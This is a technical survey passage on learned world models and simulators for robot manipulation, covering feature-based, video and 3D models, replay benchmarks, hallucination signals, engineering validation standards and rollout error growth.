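A world model does not need to be given a friction coefficient, because it learns the effects of friction from the recordings used to train it. However, it is unreliable for objects and movements that the recordings do not cover. In the faster kind of world model, an encoder reduces each camera image to a grid of numbers, called features, and the model predicts how these features will change instead of predicting images.

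*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes its encoder from DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images, and leaves it unchanged. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. A small network converts the robot's action into another list, which the program attaches to every patch. A larger network then predicts the patch lists for the next frame. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the lists DINOv2 produces for the actual next frame. It requires recordings of actions and images, but no rewards or labels for success.

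The user specifies the goal with a photograph of the desired result. The program encodes the photograph into features z_g, predicts the features ẑ_T that an action sequence would lead to after T steps, and computes the cost

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖².

The planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. The same model can therefore work for any goal that someone can photograph, without new training. Zhou and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including moving a rope and gathering scattered particles into a square, but only with simulated robots.

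V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, works in a similar way and has controlled real arms. Its encoder learned from general video, and its 300-million-parameter predictor learned from less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the change in how far it is open. The predictor receives actions, gripper states and image features in alternation. In part of its training, it continues from its own output for a second step, which reduces the build-up of errors in a rollout.

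The score is again the distance between the predicted features and those of a goal image, measured here as the sum of absolute differences. The planner samples 800 candidate actions, then samples again around the best ones, repeating this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new image and plans again. In the tests, it planned only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 cm.

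The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and the robot attempted each task ten times in each laboratory. Overall, it succeeded in 80% of attempts to pick up and place a cup and 65% with a box. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of attempts with the cup but only 25% with the box, which requires more precise control of the gripper's opening. Picking and placing also required a person to divide the task into steps short enough for the model, using three goal images that showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place.

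The model has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" points for the robot, often without the robot's base in view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout. In one reaching test, the goal required a 10 cm movement, but the best-scoring action was about 5 cm. Replanning can correct such an underestimate in free space, but it may come too late when the robot is about to push something off a table.

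Distance between features is also a crude measure of success, because a small visual difference may separate a held block from a dropped one. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows cases on DINO-WM in which feature distance fails and a heatmap-based score succeeds. A heatmap gives the probability of each object position, so the planner can prefer a grasp whose predicted outcome has low uncertainty.

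### World models that predict video

A video model predicts images, which people can inspect and other programs can evaluate. Most current video models use diffusion, which turns random noise into video over several passes through a large network. The repeated passes are the main reason these models are slow.

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of such models from NVIDIA with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. Training sequences contain an action between each video frame and the next. Each frame is a compressed representation of several camera images, and each action gives the change in the gripper's position and orientation and how far the gripper is open. To predict the result of an action, the program supplies the action intact and the future frames as noise, and the network restores the frames. Given the frames intact and the action as noise, the same network infers which action explains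 the video. It can also generate the action and the video together. Each type of robot has its own input layer, so robots with different controls can share the rest of the network. The 64-billion-parameter version is only slightly better at predicting robot video than the 16-billion version, scoring 26.0 compared with 25.5.

*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator that has only 2 billion parameters and receives actions as pictures. For each camera view, the program draws a circle where the gripper will be. The circle's size shows the distance from the camera, its shade shows how far the gripper is open, and short coloured lines show the orientation. A separate map gives the viewing direction of every pixel, because some of the cameras move with the arms. The simulator was trained on thousands of hours of real robot recordings, including failed attempts.

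Video models can predict effects that no one programmed. When a robot pulled out a lamp's plug, GE-Sim 2.0 predicted that the lamp would go dark. In a physics engine, someone would have had to program the link between the plug and the light. Other test tasks included pouring water and folding towels, with rollouts of 50 seconds.

GE-Sim 2.0 uses a written description of the subtask instead of a goal image, and a separate vision-language model labels each predicted frame as success or not. That model classified about 79% of generated videos correctly on average, but only 65% for towel folding, so it would misclassify even perfect predictions fairly often.

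*V-JEPA 2* gives the clearest figures on planning time, comparing V-JEPA 2-AC with an earlier Cosmos video model, released in 2025, that the researchers adapted to the same arm. On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics processor, planning each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 minutes with Cosmos. The difference in speed per candidate is larger, because V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 candidates in that time, or 500 a second, while Cosmos evaluated 800, or about 3 a second. In the laboratory where both ran, V-JEPA 2-AC picked and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, and Cosmos never succeeded with either. The pick-and-place task took 18 actions, so planning alone would take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

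Video models have become faster since then. *GE-Sim 2.0* reports generating 25 frames in 2.3 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor, and by skipping frames the model can make those 25 cover the time span of 100. At that rate, running 30 candidates one after another would still take 69 seconds. The researchers used the model to evaluate controllers and produce training data, not to choose actions during operation. *WorldOracle* (2026) tests how well the predictions of seven such models, including Cosmos 3 Nano and GE-Sim 2.0, match reality.

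Hours of video are a poor measure of a training set's value for rehearsal. Demonstrations mostly contain sensible actions, but a planner has to tell good actions from bad ones in the same situation. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 possible outcomes from one starting state. A model trained on demonstrations matched the action to the right outcome in 21.1% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. Adding recordings of alternative actions raised this to 71.3%. For a robot that will rehearse, a few hours of deliberately varied actions, including failures, may be more useful than many more hours of demonstrations.

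### Predicting in three dimensions

In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues predict the scene in three dimensions because a flat image does not show what lies behind the gripper. Three fixed cameras and two on the robot's wrists produce a cloud of coloured points. An encoder sorts the points into small cubes, called voxels, and compresses them. A second network predicts the next set of compressed voxels from the current set and the robot's action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into points that can be viewed from any angle.

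Voxels help because they stay in fixed places. The points in a point cloud have no natural order, and their number changes from moment to moment, so a network has no stable target to predict. Other 3D models solve this by tracking each point over time, which is difficult when cloth folds over itself or a hand covers an object.

The model makes each prediction in one step, without diffusion, and runs at over 50 frames a second on an RTX 5090. It handles cloth, jointed objects and objects turned within the hand. It needs five well-placed cameras and a workspace marked out by hand. It also assumes that everything outside the workspace stands still or moves predictably, which would not hold if a person walked into the surrounding area. The designers warn that the cloth looks strange when a user moves the arms to places absent from the training data. Controllers trained only in this model have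 run on real robots, which is encouraging but does not test the model as a rehearsal simulator.

Another kind of hybrid uses a physics engine to compute what happens and a video model to render it. In *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026), the simulated grasp matches the real one in about 70% of episodes, which the paper describes as too unreliable for flagging errors. Ropes and cloth move as if they were rigid. The video model does not supply the missing physics, so the video may look convincing but is no more reliable than the simulation.

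### Models of the robot's own body

All of these simulators need a description of the robot. Engineers usually provide a file listing its part lengths, joints and masses, which becomes wrong if a part bends or breaks. A robot can instead learn a self-model, a simulator of its own body. MURPHY's learned model of its arm was an early, simple example.

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) had a four-legged robot work out its own structure. The robot made a movement, recorded its sensor readings and generated several candidate models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, so that the outcome would rule out as many wrong models as possible. After several cycles, it used the best model to develop a gait in simulation. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot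 revised its model and found a different gait.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced those sensor readings with video. A robot used brief recordings of its own movements, rather than an engineer's description of its joints, to learn a model of its shape and how its motors move it. It could then use the model to plan movements, notice damage and adapt to it.

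The data for a self-model are easy to collect because the robot produces them by moving. But its first movements happen before the model is reliable, so they need to be slow and in a clear space. A self-model also contains no cups, tables or people, so it has to be combined with a model of the surroundings for anything beyond moving through empty space.

### Checking one simulator against another

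Bongard's robot used disagreement between models to choose its next experiment. A robot can also delay acting when its models disagree. Jiang, Sun and colleagues tried this in *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (November 2026) with a physics engine and a learned video model.

The researchers began with a photograph from the head camera of a GR-1 humanoid robot. Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, rebuilt the scene in the MuJoCo physics engine, and the researchers scripted candidate grasps and ran them there. To give the video model the same motion without revealing what had happened in MuJoCo, they rendered the simulated motion again with all movable objects removed. A network extracted a compact code for the robot's movement from this rendering, and the video model used the code to predict what would follow from the original photograph.

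In two of the three cases the researchers show, the physics engine and the video model agreed, once on a successful placement and once on a failed grasp. In the third, the physics engine predicted that the robot would lift a salt shaker, while the video model predicted that the shaker would stay on the table. The rebuilt scene may explain the disagreement, because Opus 5.5 had turned the small, tapered glass shakers into taller, plain cylinders. A grasp that fits the cylinder might miss the real shaker. The robot never carried out the grasp, so nobody knows which prediction was right, and three cases are too few to show how often comparing the simulators would help.

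Suppose, for illustration, that a robot tests each action in two simulators, each of which correctly predicts success or failure in 80% of cases, and that their mistakes are independent. Their predictions differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases and are both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When the predictions match, which happens in 68% of cases, they are wrong in 4/68, or about 6%. The robot would have to examine or abandon about a third of its actions, but the error rate among the rest would fall from 20% to about 6%.

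Agreement between the two simulators is informative only if they sometimes make different mistakes. Removing the objects from the rendering eliminates one source of shared error, because the video model cannot copy the physics engine's result. But both simulators start from the same photograph, so a lamp wire hidden behind the shaker would be missing from both predictions. Both might then predict success for a grasp that pulls the lamp off the table. A second camera view would reduce that risk more than a third simulator would.

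### Matching the simulator to the task

The table lists the figures reported for each kind of simulator. They come from different tasks and hardware, so only the rows for V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos are directly comparable. The success rates in those rows come from one laboratory, which tested both.

| Simulator | Preparation or data | Speed | Horizon | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine: Gazebo (Rockel and colleagues) | Modelled object and surroundings, standard friction | 0.42 times real time | A whole drive, 32 to 45 s | Chose slow driving, which kept a pepper mill upright |
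| Compressed states: V-JEPA 2-AC (*V-JEPA 2*) | Under 62 hours of robot video, plus a trained encoder | 16 s per action | One action | Picked and placed a cup in 80% of trials, a box in 50% |
| Video: Cosmos, 2025 version (*V-JEPA 2*) | 20 million hours of general video, plus robot video | 4 min per action | One action | Picked and placed neither |
| Video: *GE-Sim 2.0* | Thousands of hours of robot recordings | 25 frames in 2.3 s | 50 s | Used for evaluation and training, not for rehearsal |
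| 3D: Wang and colleagues | Recordings from five cameras | Over 50 frames per second | Long rollouts, no fixed limit | Ran controllers trained in the model |
| Self-model: Bongard, Zykov and Lipson | The robot's own movements | That of the physics engine it runs in | A walking gait | Walked again after losing part of a leg |

For free motion, such as moving an empty gripper across a room, the outcome depends almost entirely on geometry. A physics engine with simple collision shapes is the best choice, because it is fast and its errors are easy to trace. If the robot's body may change, a self-model can replace the engineer's description of it. A video model would use far more computation than such a simple problem needs.

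For rigid contact, such as grasping a box or carrying a mill, a physics engine is still the first choice if the robot can measure the shapes and has time to do it. Mass and friction will remain uncertain, so the planner should simulate each action with several plausible values and prefer actions that succeed with all of them. If the objects are unfamiliar and the scene is static, a compressed-state model can plan short movements, or a learned model can check the action chosen with the physics engine.

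A learned model is the better choice for cloth and liquids if its training data cover the material and a range of actions, including failed ones. A 3D model is better when the necessary cameras are available and the robot has to decide quickly. If no model has been trained on anything similar, a rehearsal provides little evidence about whether an action will work, and the robot should move slowly, in small steps it can reverse, or leave the task to a person.

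## Measuring whether the simulator predicts what really happens

Even a suitable kind of simulator may make wrong predictions for a particular robot. A replay test checks this directly. A team records the robot carrying out an action, including the starting state and every motor command, then runs the simulator from the same state with the same commands and compares the two results. Blum and colleagues used a test of this kind to measure the corridor robots' reality gap.

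Over H steps, the real robot passes through the states s₁ to s_H, and the simulator predicts ŝ₁ to ŝ_H from the same starting state s₀ and the same actions. For a driving robot, the distance between s_H and ŝ_H may be all the team needs to measure. For a grasp, the team also has to compare outcomes, such as whether the gripper is holding the object, because a very small distance can separate a hold from a miss.

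The simulator has to run the real robot's commands exactly as recorded. A controller that reacted to simulated images would issue different commands, making it impossible to separate the simulator's errors from the controller's. The recordings also have to include failures, because a simulator that always predicts success would look accurate if tested only on successes.

### Replaying 335 real episodes

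*WorldOracle*, a benchmark from October 2026, applies the replay test to learned video models. Of the nine robot benchmarks the paper compares, it is the only one that gives models recorded motor commands and checks the result against the real run those commands came from.

The test set contains 335 episodes, or 9.7 hours of video. People operated a two-armed AgiBot G2 robot in 100 episodes and a pair of YAM arms in 75, and used their own hands in another 100. A learned controller drove the AgiBot in the remaining 60. The four tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, which cover rigid, soft, liquid and jointed objects. Each human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts. About 40% of these attempts fail, for example because the gripper closes on nothing, a towel slides off the rod, or water spills on the table. The water is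 coloured to make spills visible.

A model receives the first image and the whole sequence of commands, and must predict the rest of the episode without seeing another real image. It generates the video in short blocks, each continuing from the last. Four measures, each scored from 0 to 100, then compare the prediction with the real recording.

Physical state correctness measures how well the simulator predicts the outcome of an attempt. GPT-5.5, a language model that can interpret images, writes short statements about the real image at the end of each attempt, such as "The blue towel is on the table on the right". It then judges whether each statement is true of the predicted image. The score is the percentage judged true, averaged over attempts.

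Interaction spatial alignment measures position. A program matches small patches of the arm and objects in the real image to patches in the predicted one, and takes the median displacement d in pixels. The score is

100 × q_d × q_c³,

where q_d = (150 − d)/120, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and q_c is the confidence of the match on the same range. An object 60 pixels out of place scores 75 if the match is certain, but only 38 if the confidence is 0.8. The cube prevents a doubtful match from earning a high score.

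Key interaction area fidelity measures appearance only inside the outlines of the arm and the objects, so a static background cannot raise the score. It is the geometric mean of three similarity measures, so one poor value pulls the result down sharply. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63. Multi-view action coherence applies only to models that predict several camera views, and measures whether the arm is in the right place in all three views.

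Five of the seven models ran on the AgiBot G2 after further training on 30 hours of recordings from that robot. The other two predict human hands. The table gives the AgiBot scores for the first 30 seconds and for whole episodes of about two minutes. The overall score is the average of the first three measures.

| Model | Outcomes, 30 s | Outcomes, whole | Position, 30 s | Position, whole | Overall, 30 s | Overall, whole |
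|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Cosmos 3 ranks second over 30 seconds but last over whole episodes. IRASim, the weakest model over 30 seconds, overtakes Cosmos 3 at 70 seconds. GE-Sim 2.0 leads throughout, but its overall score also falls, from 86.1 at 10 seconds to 63.4 at two minutes. A robot that replans every few seconds uses only the start of each prediction, so its designers could choose the wrong model if they relied on a ranking based on two-minute videos.

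The outcome scores are hard to interpret because many statements describe objects that the robot did not touch during the attempt. A model that repeated the first image for two minutes would still get some of these statements right, so a score of 33 may include few correct predictions of change.

### How a model follows the arm and invents the grasp

In one episode the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the predicted video shows it lifting the fruit. Researchers call a plausible prediction that does not match what happened a hallucination. A hallucinated success is the most dangerous kind of error for a robot that rehearses, because the execution gate would approve an action that fails.

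All the models in the benchmark place the arm more accurately than the objects. In the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot, Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scores 78.8 and 29.1. This is probably because the commands already specify where the arm goes. GE-Sim 2.0 receives them as drawings of the gripper's position in each camera view. A model can use the commands to draw the arm correctly without predicting any physics, but they do not specify whether an object moves with the gripper. That depends on contact over a few millimetres, which the gripper often hides from the camera.

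When the image leaves the outcome unclear, the model predicts what usually happened in its training data. About 20% of the attempts in the AgiBot training set fail. A model that could not tell a good grasp from a near miss, and so always predicted success, would be right about 80% of the time on those recordings and about 60% of the time on the test set, but wrong about every failure. Always predicting success would look even more accurate on most collections of robot demonstrations, because they contain even fewer failures.

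Position and outcome need separate scores because a prediction can do well on one and badly on the other. In a drawer episode, the predicted arm moved almost as the real one did and scored 80.8 for position, but the outcome score was 0 because the video showed the drawer still open after the robot had closed it. In a towel episode, the prediction scored 100 for outcome because it ended with the yellow towel in the gripper, as really happened, but the arm and towel followed a very different path and scored only 9.7 for position. A planner that checked only the final state would accept the towel prediction, even though the real arm might hit something on its actual path.

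### Checking the judges

*WorldOracle* scores predictions automatically, so it checked those scores against human judgments. It showed 119 people a total of 128 pairs of predictions next to the real recording, and asked which prediction in each pair was better on a given measure. The automatic scores agreed with 88.1% to 93.2% of the choices, depending on the measure.

GPT-5.5 also judged all of its own statements true of the real images they described. This shows that it is consistent, but a judge that accepted everything would pass the same check. A better test used 40 events in which something had changed since the previous attempt. The researchers replaced the correct final image with the one from the end of the previous attempt, which contradicted the new statement. The outcome score fell by 67.9% on average, much more than the other three measures, which suggests that the judge still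 accepted roughly a third of the wrong outcomes. This is partly because it was instructed to mark fruit statements false only for clear contradictions. The published outcome scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

The multi-view measure is also fairly insensitive to timing. Delaying one camera by a second lowered the score by only 4.4%. A team whose robot has to catch or avoid moving objects would need a stricter timing test.

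Automatic judges do worse on broader questions. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked several vision-language models whether a generated video showed the robot completing its task, and compared their answers with human labels for 468 samples. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, was right 74.4% of the time. Some judges called too many attempts successful and others too few, and combining them did not cancel the errors. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is loose because the models and videos differ, but it is sensible to ask about one visible fact at a time. A person should still check a sample of the verdicts, particularly verdicts of success.

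### Thin training data and where errors will occur

A replay test can cover only some of the situations a robot will meet, so it would help to know in advance where the model is likely to fail. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) traces most hallucinations to situations and actions that are rare in the training data. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, and found that errors concentrated at the edges of the region the data covered.

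Three kinds of hallucination can make the simulator's predictions wrong. First, the encoder can misrepresent the starting image, for example by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of a maze from the training set, so the rehearsal starts in the wrong layout. Second, the model can ignore the action and predict much the same future whatever the robot does, so it can't help the robot choose between actions. Third, the rollout can drift into an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

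Three signals can warn of these errors during operation without any further training:

- The program converts a predicted compressed state ẑ into an image and encodes the image again. The difference, u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, is large if the prediction does not correspond to an image the encoder can represent.
- The model refines each prediction in several steps. If the prediction keeps changing in the later steps, the situation and the action have not given the model enough to settle on an answer.
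- The program makes the same prediction several times from different random noise and measures how much the results differ.

Fast scenes raise all three signals even when the prediction is good, so the program divides each by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 recordings not used in training, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error. The recordings came from the same 200 tasks, and each lasted 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds.

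A correlation of 0.80 is high enough to help rank predictions by risk, but some bad predictions will still get a low warning value. Hallucinated successes could be among them. If nearly all the training grasps succeeded, every random start may produce the same successful grasp, and the third signal would show agreement. Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks and leave open whether the signals work with the sensor noise and hidden objects that a real robot encounters.

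Their experiments also support the claim that more suitable data reduces the errors. Sampling the training data equally across tasks, instead of letting the longest recordings dominate, improved all three signals and the rollouts. They then collected 50 episodes for each of ten new tasks in different ways and used the retrained model to plan. Without new data, planning scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. Episodes chosen because the first warning signal was high raised the score to 0.325, and episodes from expert controllers or human players raised it to 0.362. Episodes of random actions lowered it to 0.228. A team that finds errors in a replay test should therefore record more data from the situations where the errors occurred.

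### Rankings that reverse

The best model on one robot may be poor on another if errors depend on the training data. Khose and colleagues found this when they compared five video models on recordings of two robots, the GR1 humanoid and an AgiBot. They scored each video for objects that appeared, vanished, drifted or jumped without a counterpart in the real recording, with 0 as the best score. Cosmos Predict2, a model trained for robotics, came first on the GR1 with 0.396 and last on the AgiBot with 0.699. HunyuanVideo 1.5, a general video model, came third on the GR1 with 0.482 and first on the AgiBot with 0.596. Every model did worse on the AgiBot, but the robotics model's score worsened much more, apparently because its specialized training helped only on familiar material and made its predictions worse elsewhere.

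These models worked from a written instruction rather than motor commands, so a generated video could differ from the recording because the robot did the task in another valid way. *WorldOracle* removes this ambiguity, and the models' ranking on outcomes still reverses between robots. On whole AgiBot episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scores 60.3 for outcomes and Cosmos 3 scores 33.4. On the YAM arms, GE-Sim 2.0 scores 49.4 and Cosmos 3 scores 62.9. GE-Sim 2.0 keeps the best overall score on both robots, but its lead in the first 30 seconds falls from 19.9 points on the AgiBot to 6.8 on the YAM arms. Its developers had pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, which closely resembles the G2, and the extra training data for the YAM arms matched the test scenes less well. A team can use a leaderboard to choose which models to try, but not to tell which one will work on a different robot.

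Averages can also hide a reversal within a single dataset. On the GR1, the newer Cosmos Predict2.5 had a worse average than Predict2 at the same settings (0.501 compared with 0.406). Much of the difference came from clips that Predict2 handled well but on which Predict2.5 failed almost completely. For a robot, a few disastrous predictions may matter more than a slightly worse average, so a team should look at the worst cases as well as the mean.

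### When imagined runs succeed more often than real ones

*Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* (2016) shows why the share of rehearsed actions that reach their goal is a poor guide to the real success rate. A person drove a wheeled robot along three routes through a simulated apartment, four times each. The program stored short sequences of laser readings and motor commands, and learned to predict what came next. It could then control the robot or, with the motors disconnected, imagine the trip by feeding its own predicted readings back in. Because the apartment was simulated, the "real" trips in this study also took place in simulation.

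The researchers combined three starting points with three goals and ran each of the nine combinations 20 times in imagination and 20 times in action. Six of the combinations required a new route. The robot reached the correct goal in 75% of imagined runs and 65% of acted ones, a wrong goal in 7% and 29%, and no goal in 18% and 6%. The researchers link the higher success rate in imagination to smaller prediction errors. An imagined run contains only readings that the program has produced from memory, so nothing unexpected interrupts it.

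Even some successful imagined runs were wrong. On the way from the bed to the elevator, the readings in a doorway resembled those in front of the elevator, and the program skipped the corridor between them. The imagined trip took 18 seconds and the acted one 29. A planner using this rollout would have underestimated the trip by more than a third and would not have checked the corridor for obstacles. On the way from the storage room to the television, the robot took 17.5 seconds to leave the storage room in the imagined run, but only 4 in the acted one.

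The gap of ten percentage points is 18 runs out of 180, so its exact size is uncertain. The test did not include a search for high-scoring actions, which could have widened the gap.

### Realistic video or correct outcomes

Many evaluations of video models measure how realistic the video looks. A team can often do this without operating the robot, and it gets a value for every frame, whereas a ten-second grasp yields a single success or failure. Realism also affects whether the outcome can be judged, since neither a person nor a program can tell whether a badly blurred gripper is empty. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combines 22 measures of realism, physics and planning into a score whose correlation with human preferences is more than 0.93.

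The same benchmark shows that such preferences may reveal little about how well a model works on a robot. Fan and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers motor commands from video, to turn generated videos of nine tasks into actions for a real robot. Most of the video models had success rates near zero, and the best reached 40.74%. The conversion may have caused some failures, but it was the same for all the models, so it does not explain the difference between them. In *RoboWM-Bench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they ran the inferred actions in reconstructed simulations of the scenes. Their method is easier to repeat, but it tests the video models in another simulator instead of on a real robot.

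A simulator can lead to better decisions even when its video looks worse. On the *World-in-World* leaderboard, the video model Wan2.1 completes 58.3% of tasks and scores 0.478 for visual quality. After further training, it completes 62.6% but scores only 0.380. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* cites an older example, a 2005 experiment by Ziemke and colleagues in which a small wheeled robot drove blindfolded using its own predictions. The predicted sensor readings were quite different from the real ones, but the robot's path was roughly right.

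Counting outcomes works only if predictions are compared with what really happened rather than with what someone asked for. In *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven video models instructions that conflicted with the scene, such as moving an object that was not there. Some models appeared to complete the task by adding the missing object. A judge that checked only whether the video fulfilled the instruction would have scored these predictions highly.

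An outcome can also be right by luck. Reka's *WorldModelGym* therefore measures both the choice a model leads to and the accuracy of its predicted rewards. The model receives a starting state and five action sequences, which Reka has already run in the true environment, itself a simulation. A program picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and the score is

regret = (best reward − reward of the chosen sequence) / (best reward − worst reward).

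In one example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences have true rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. Choosing the best sequence gives a regret of 0, and choosing the second best gives (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or 0.59. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 0.58. A regret of 0.6 is therefore no better than guessing in this case, though it may look like moderate success on a scale from 0 to 1.

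*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that world models should be judged by the decisions they support. This is the right priority for rehearsal because the robot acts on the decision, not the picture. Outcomes should determine whether a simulator passes, while measures of realism and position are more useful for finding out why it failed. One large test of this kind, the benchmark in *GigaWorld-1*, pairs more than 324,000 simulated rollouts with real robot runs to find out what makes a video model reliable for evaluating controllers.

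### What engineering standards ask of a simulation

Aerospace and vehicle engineers have rules for deciding when to rely on a simulation. NASA published its *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During Columbia's final flight, engineers used a program to estimate the damage from a piece of insulating foam, but the program had been calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller. This was a coverage problem much like the one Hansen and Wang describe.

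The 2008 standard rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. For validation, a simulation earns a 2 if it agrees with experiments on simple test problems, a 3 if it agrees with experiments on the problem of interest, and a 4 if it agrees with data from the real system in real use. On this scale, a good leaderboard score on somebody else's robot resembles a 2, and a team needs its own recordings to go higher. Other factors include the origin of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, and how much the results change when the inputs do. The standard sets no universal pass mark. Instead, users judge how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how heavily the decision depends on the simulation.

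The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving and the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 allow manufacturers to use virtual tests as part of the evidence for a vehicle's approval. Both set five criteria for a simulation: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers have to compare virtual results with physical tests, state the conditions under which the comparison holds, and characterise the remaining uncertainty. These rules cover tests before approval, not predictions made while driving. For a robot that rehearses its actions, the most useful requirement is to state the conditions, because the robot can check whether its present situation meets them.

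### An acceptance test for one robot

A team can run a useful acceptance test with its own robot and a few days of recordings. Before recording anything, it should write down the decision the simulator will support, the horizon the planner will use, and the error it most needs to avoid. For a gripper, that error is usually a predicted success that fails in reality. The team should also set the highest acceptable rate for that error in advance, since people easily find reasons to accept a disappointing number afterwards.

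The recordings should come from the rooms, objects and cameras the robot will work with, and the starting state should come from its own sensors. Some of the actions should be ones the planner has proposed. Others should be deliberate failures, such as closing the gripper one centimetre to the side of a cup, closing it where there is no cup, or pulling a drawer by the edge of its handle. The team should run these failures at low speed with objects that are safe to drop. It should also repeat a few actions ten times from the same start. If the real robot succeeds in only seven of the ten, no simulator that predicts a single outcome can be right every time, and the action is too unreliable to approve on one rollout.

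The team then replays every recording over the full planning horizon. A model that uses random noise should run several times per recording, because a single prediction may be accurate by chance. The team should also score two trivial predictors, one that always predicts success and one that predicts that nothing moves. A simulator that barely beats them has learned little about the effects of actions.

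The results for real successes and real failures need to stay separate. Suppose 60 of 100 test actions succeed, and the simulator predicts success for 54 of those 60 and for 8 of the 40 that fail. It is right in 86% of cases, but 8 of its 62 predicted successes, or 13%, are wrong. If 10% of actions fail in daily use, about 2% of its predicted successes would be wrong. If 70% fail, perhaps because the objects are unfamiliar, 34% would be wrong. The share of failures it misses, here 8 out of 40, is the figure to compare with the limit, because it does not depend on how often the robot fails.

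Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about the share of failures a simulator misses. If a simulator catches all of 60 independent failures, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of failures of that kind. If it misses 3 of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 12%. To support a limit of 1%, it would have to catch about 300 failures without missing any.

A pass applies only to the tested objects, actions, lighting and prediction horizon, and the team should record these limits in a form the execution gate can check. If the model provides warning signals, the team can use the same recordings to check whether the signals were high for failures the model didn't predict, and to set the threshold for refusing to act. New gripper pads, a moved camera or an updated model can invalidate the result, so the team should keep the recordings of failures and replay them after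 every software change. After a hardware change, it has to record new ones.

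## Searching among imagined actions without being misled by model error

A simulator can pass an acceptance test and still mislead the planner. The test replays a fixed set of recorded actions, whereas the planner simulates hundreds or thousands of new ones, often many steps ahead, and picks the one with the best predicted result. Long rollouts and large searches can turn small errors into large ones.

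### How errors grow along a rollout

Let e be the largest error the simulator makes in a single step from a real state. In a rollout, every step after the first adds a new error to an old one, and the old one may grow. The growth factor L limits how fast: if two states are a distance d apart and the simulator applies the same action to both, the results are at most L × d apart. Writing dₖ for the distance between the predicted and real states after k steps,

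dₖ₊₁ ≤ L dₖ + e.

The rollout starts from the correct state, so d₀ = 0, d₁ ≤ e, d₂ ≤ Le + e and d₃ ≤ L²e + Le + e. After H steps, the terms add up to

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

With an error of 1 mm per step and a growth factor L of 1.1, the limit on the total error is about 16 mm after 10 steps and over 1 m after 50. If L is 1, the errors add up without growing, so the limits are 10 mm and 50 mm. If L is 0.9, old errors shrink, and the total stays below 10 mm however long the rollout runs.

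L depends largely on the physical situation. A ball settling in a bowl ends up in the same place from many starting points, so L is below 1. An arm moving through empty space has an L of about 1. At the moment of a grasp, L can be very large, because a one-millimetre difference may determine whether the cup ends up in the gripper or on the table.

The formula gives a worst case in which every error points the same way. Random errors partly cancel, so with L = 1 and random errors of about 1 mm per step along a line, the typical error after 100 steps is about 10 mm instead of 100 mm. But a score that sums a value from every step also includes the errors of all the intermediate states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the error in such a score can grow with the square of the horizon even when L is 1. If each step adds 1 mm of error in the same direction,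 the state errors of 1, 2, 3 mm and so on add up to 55 mm over 10 steps and 210 mm over 20.

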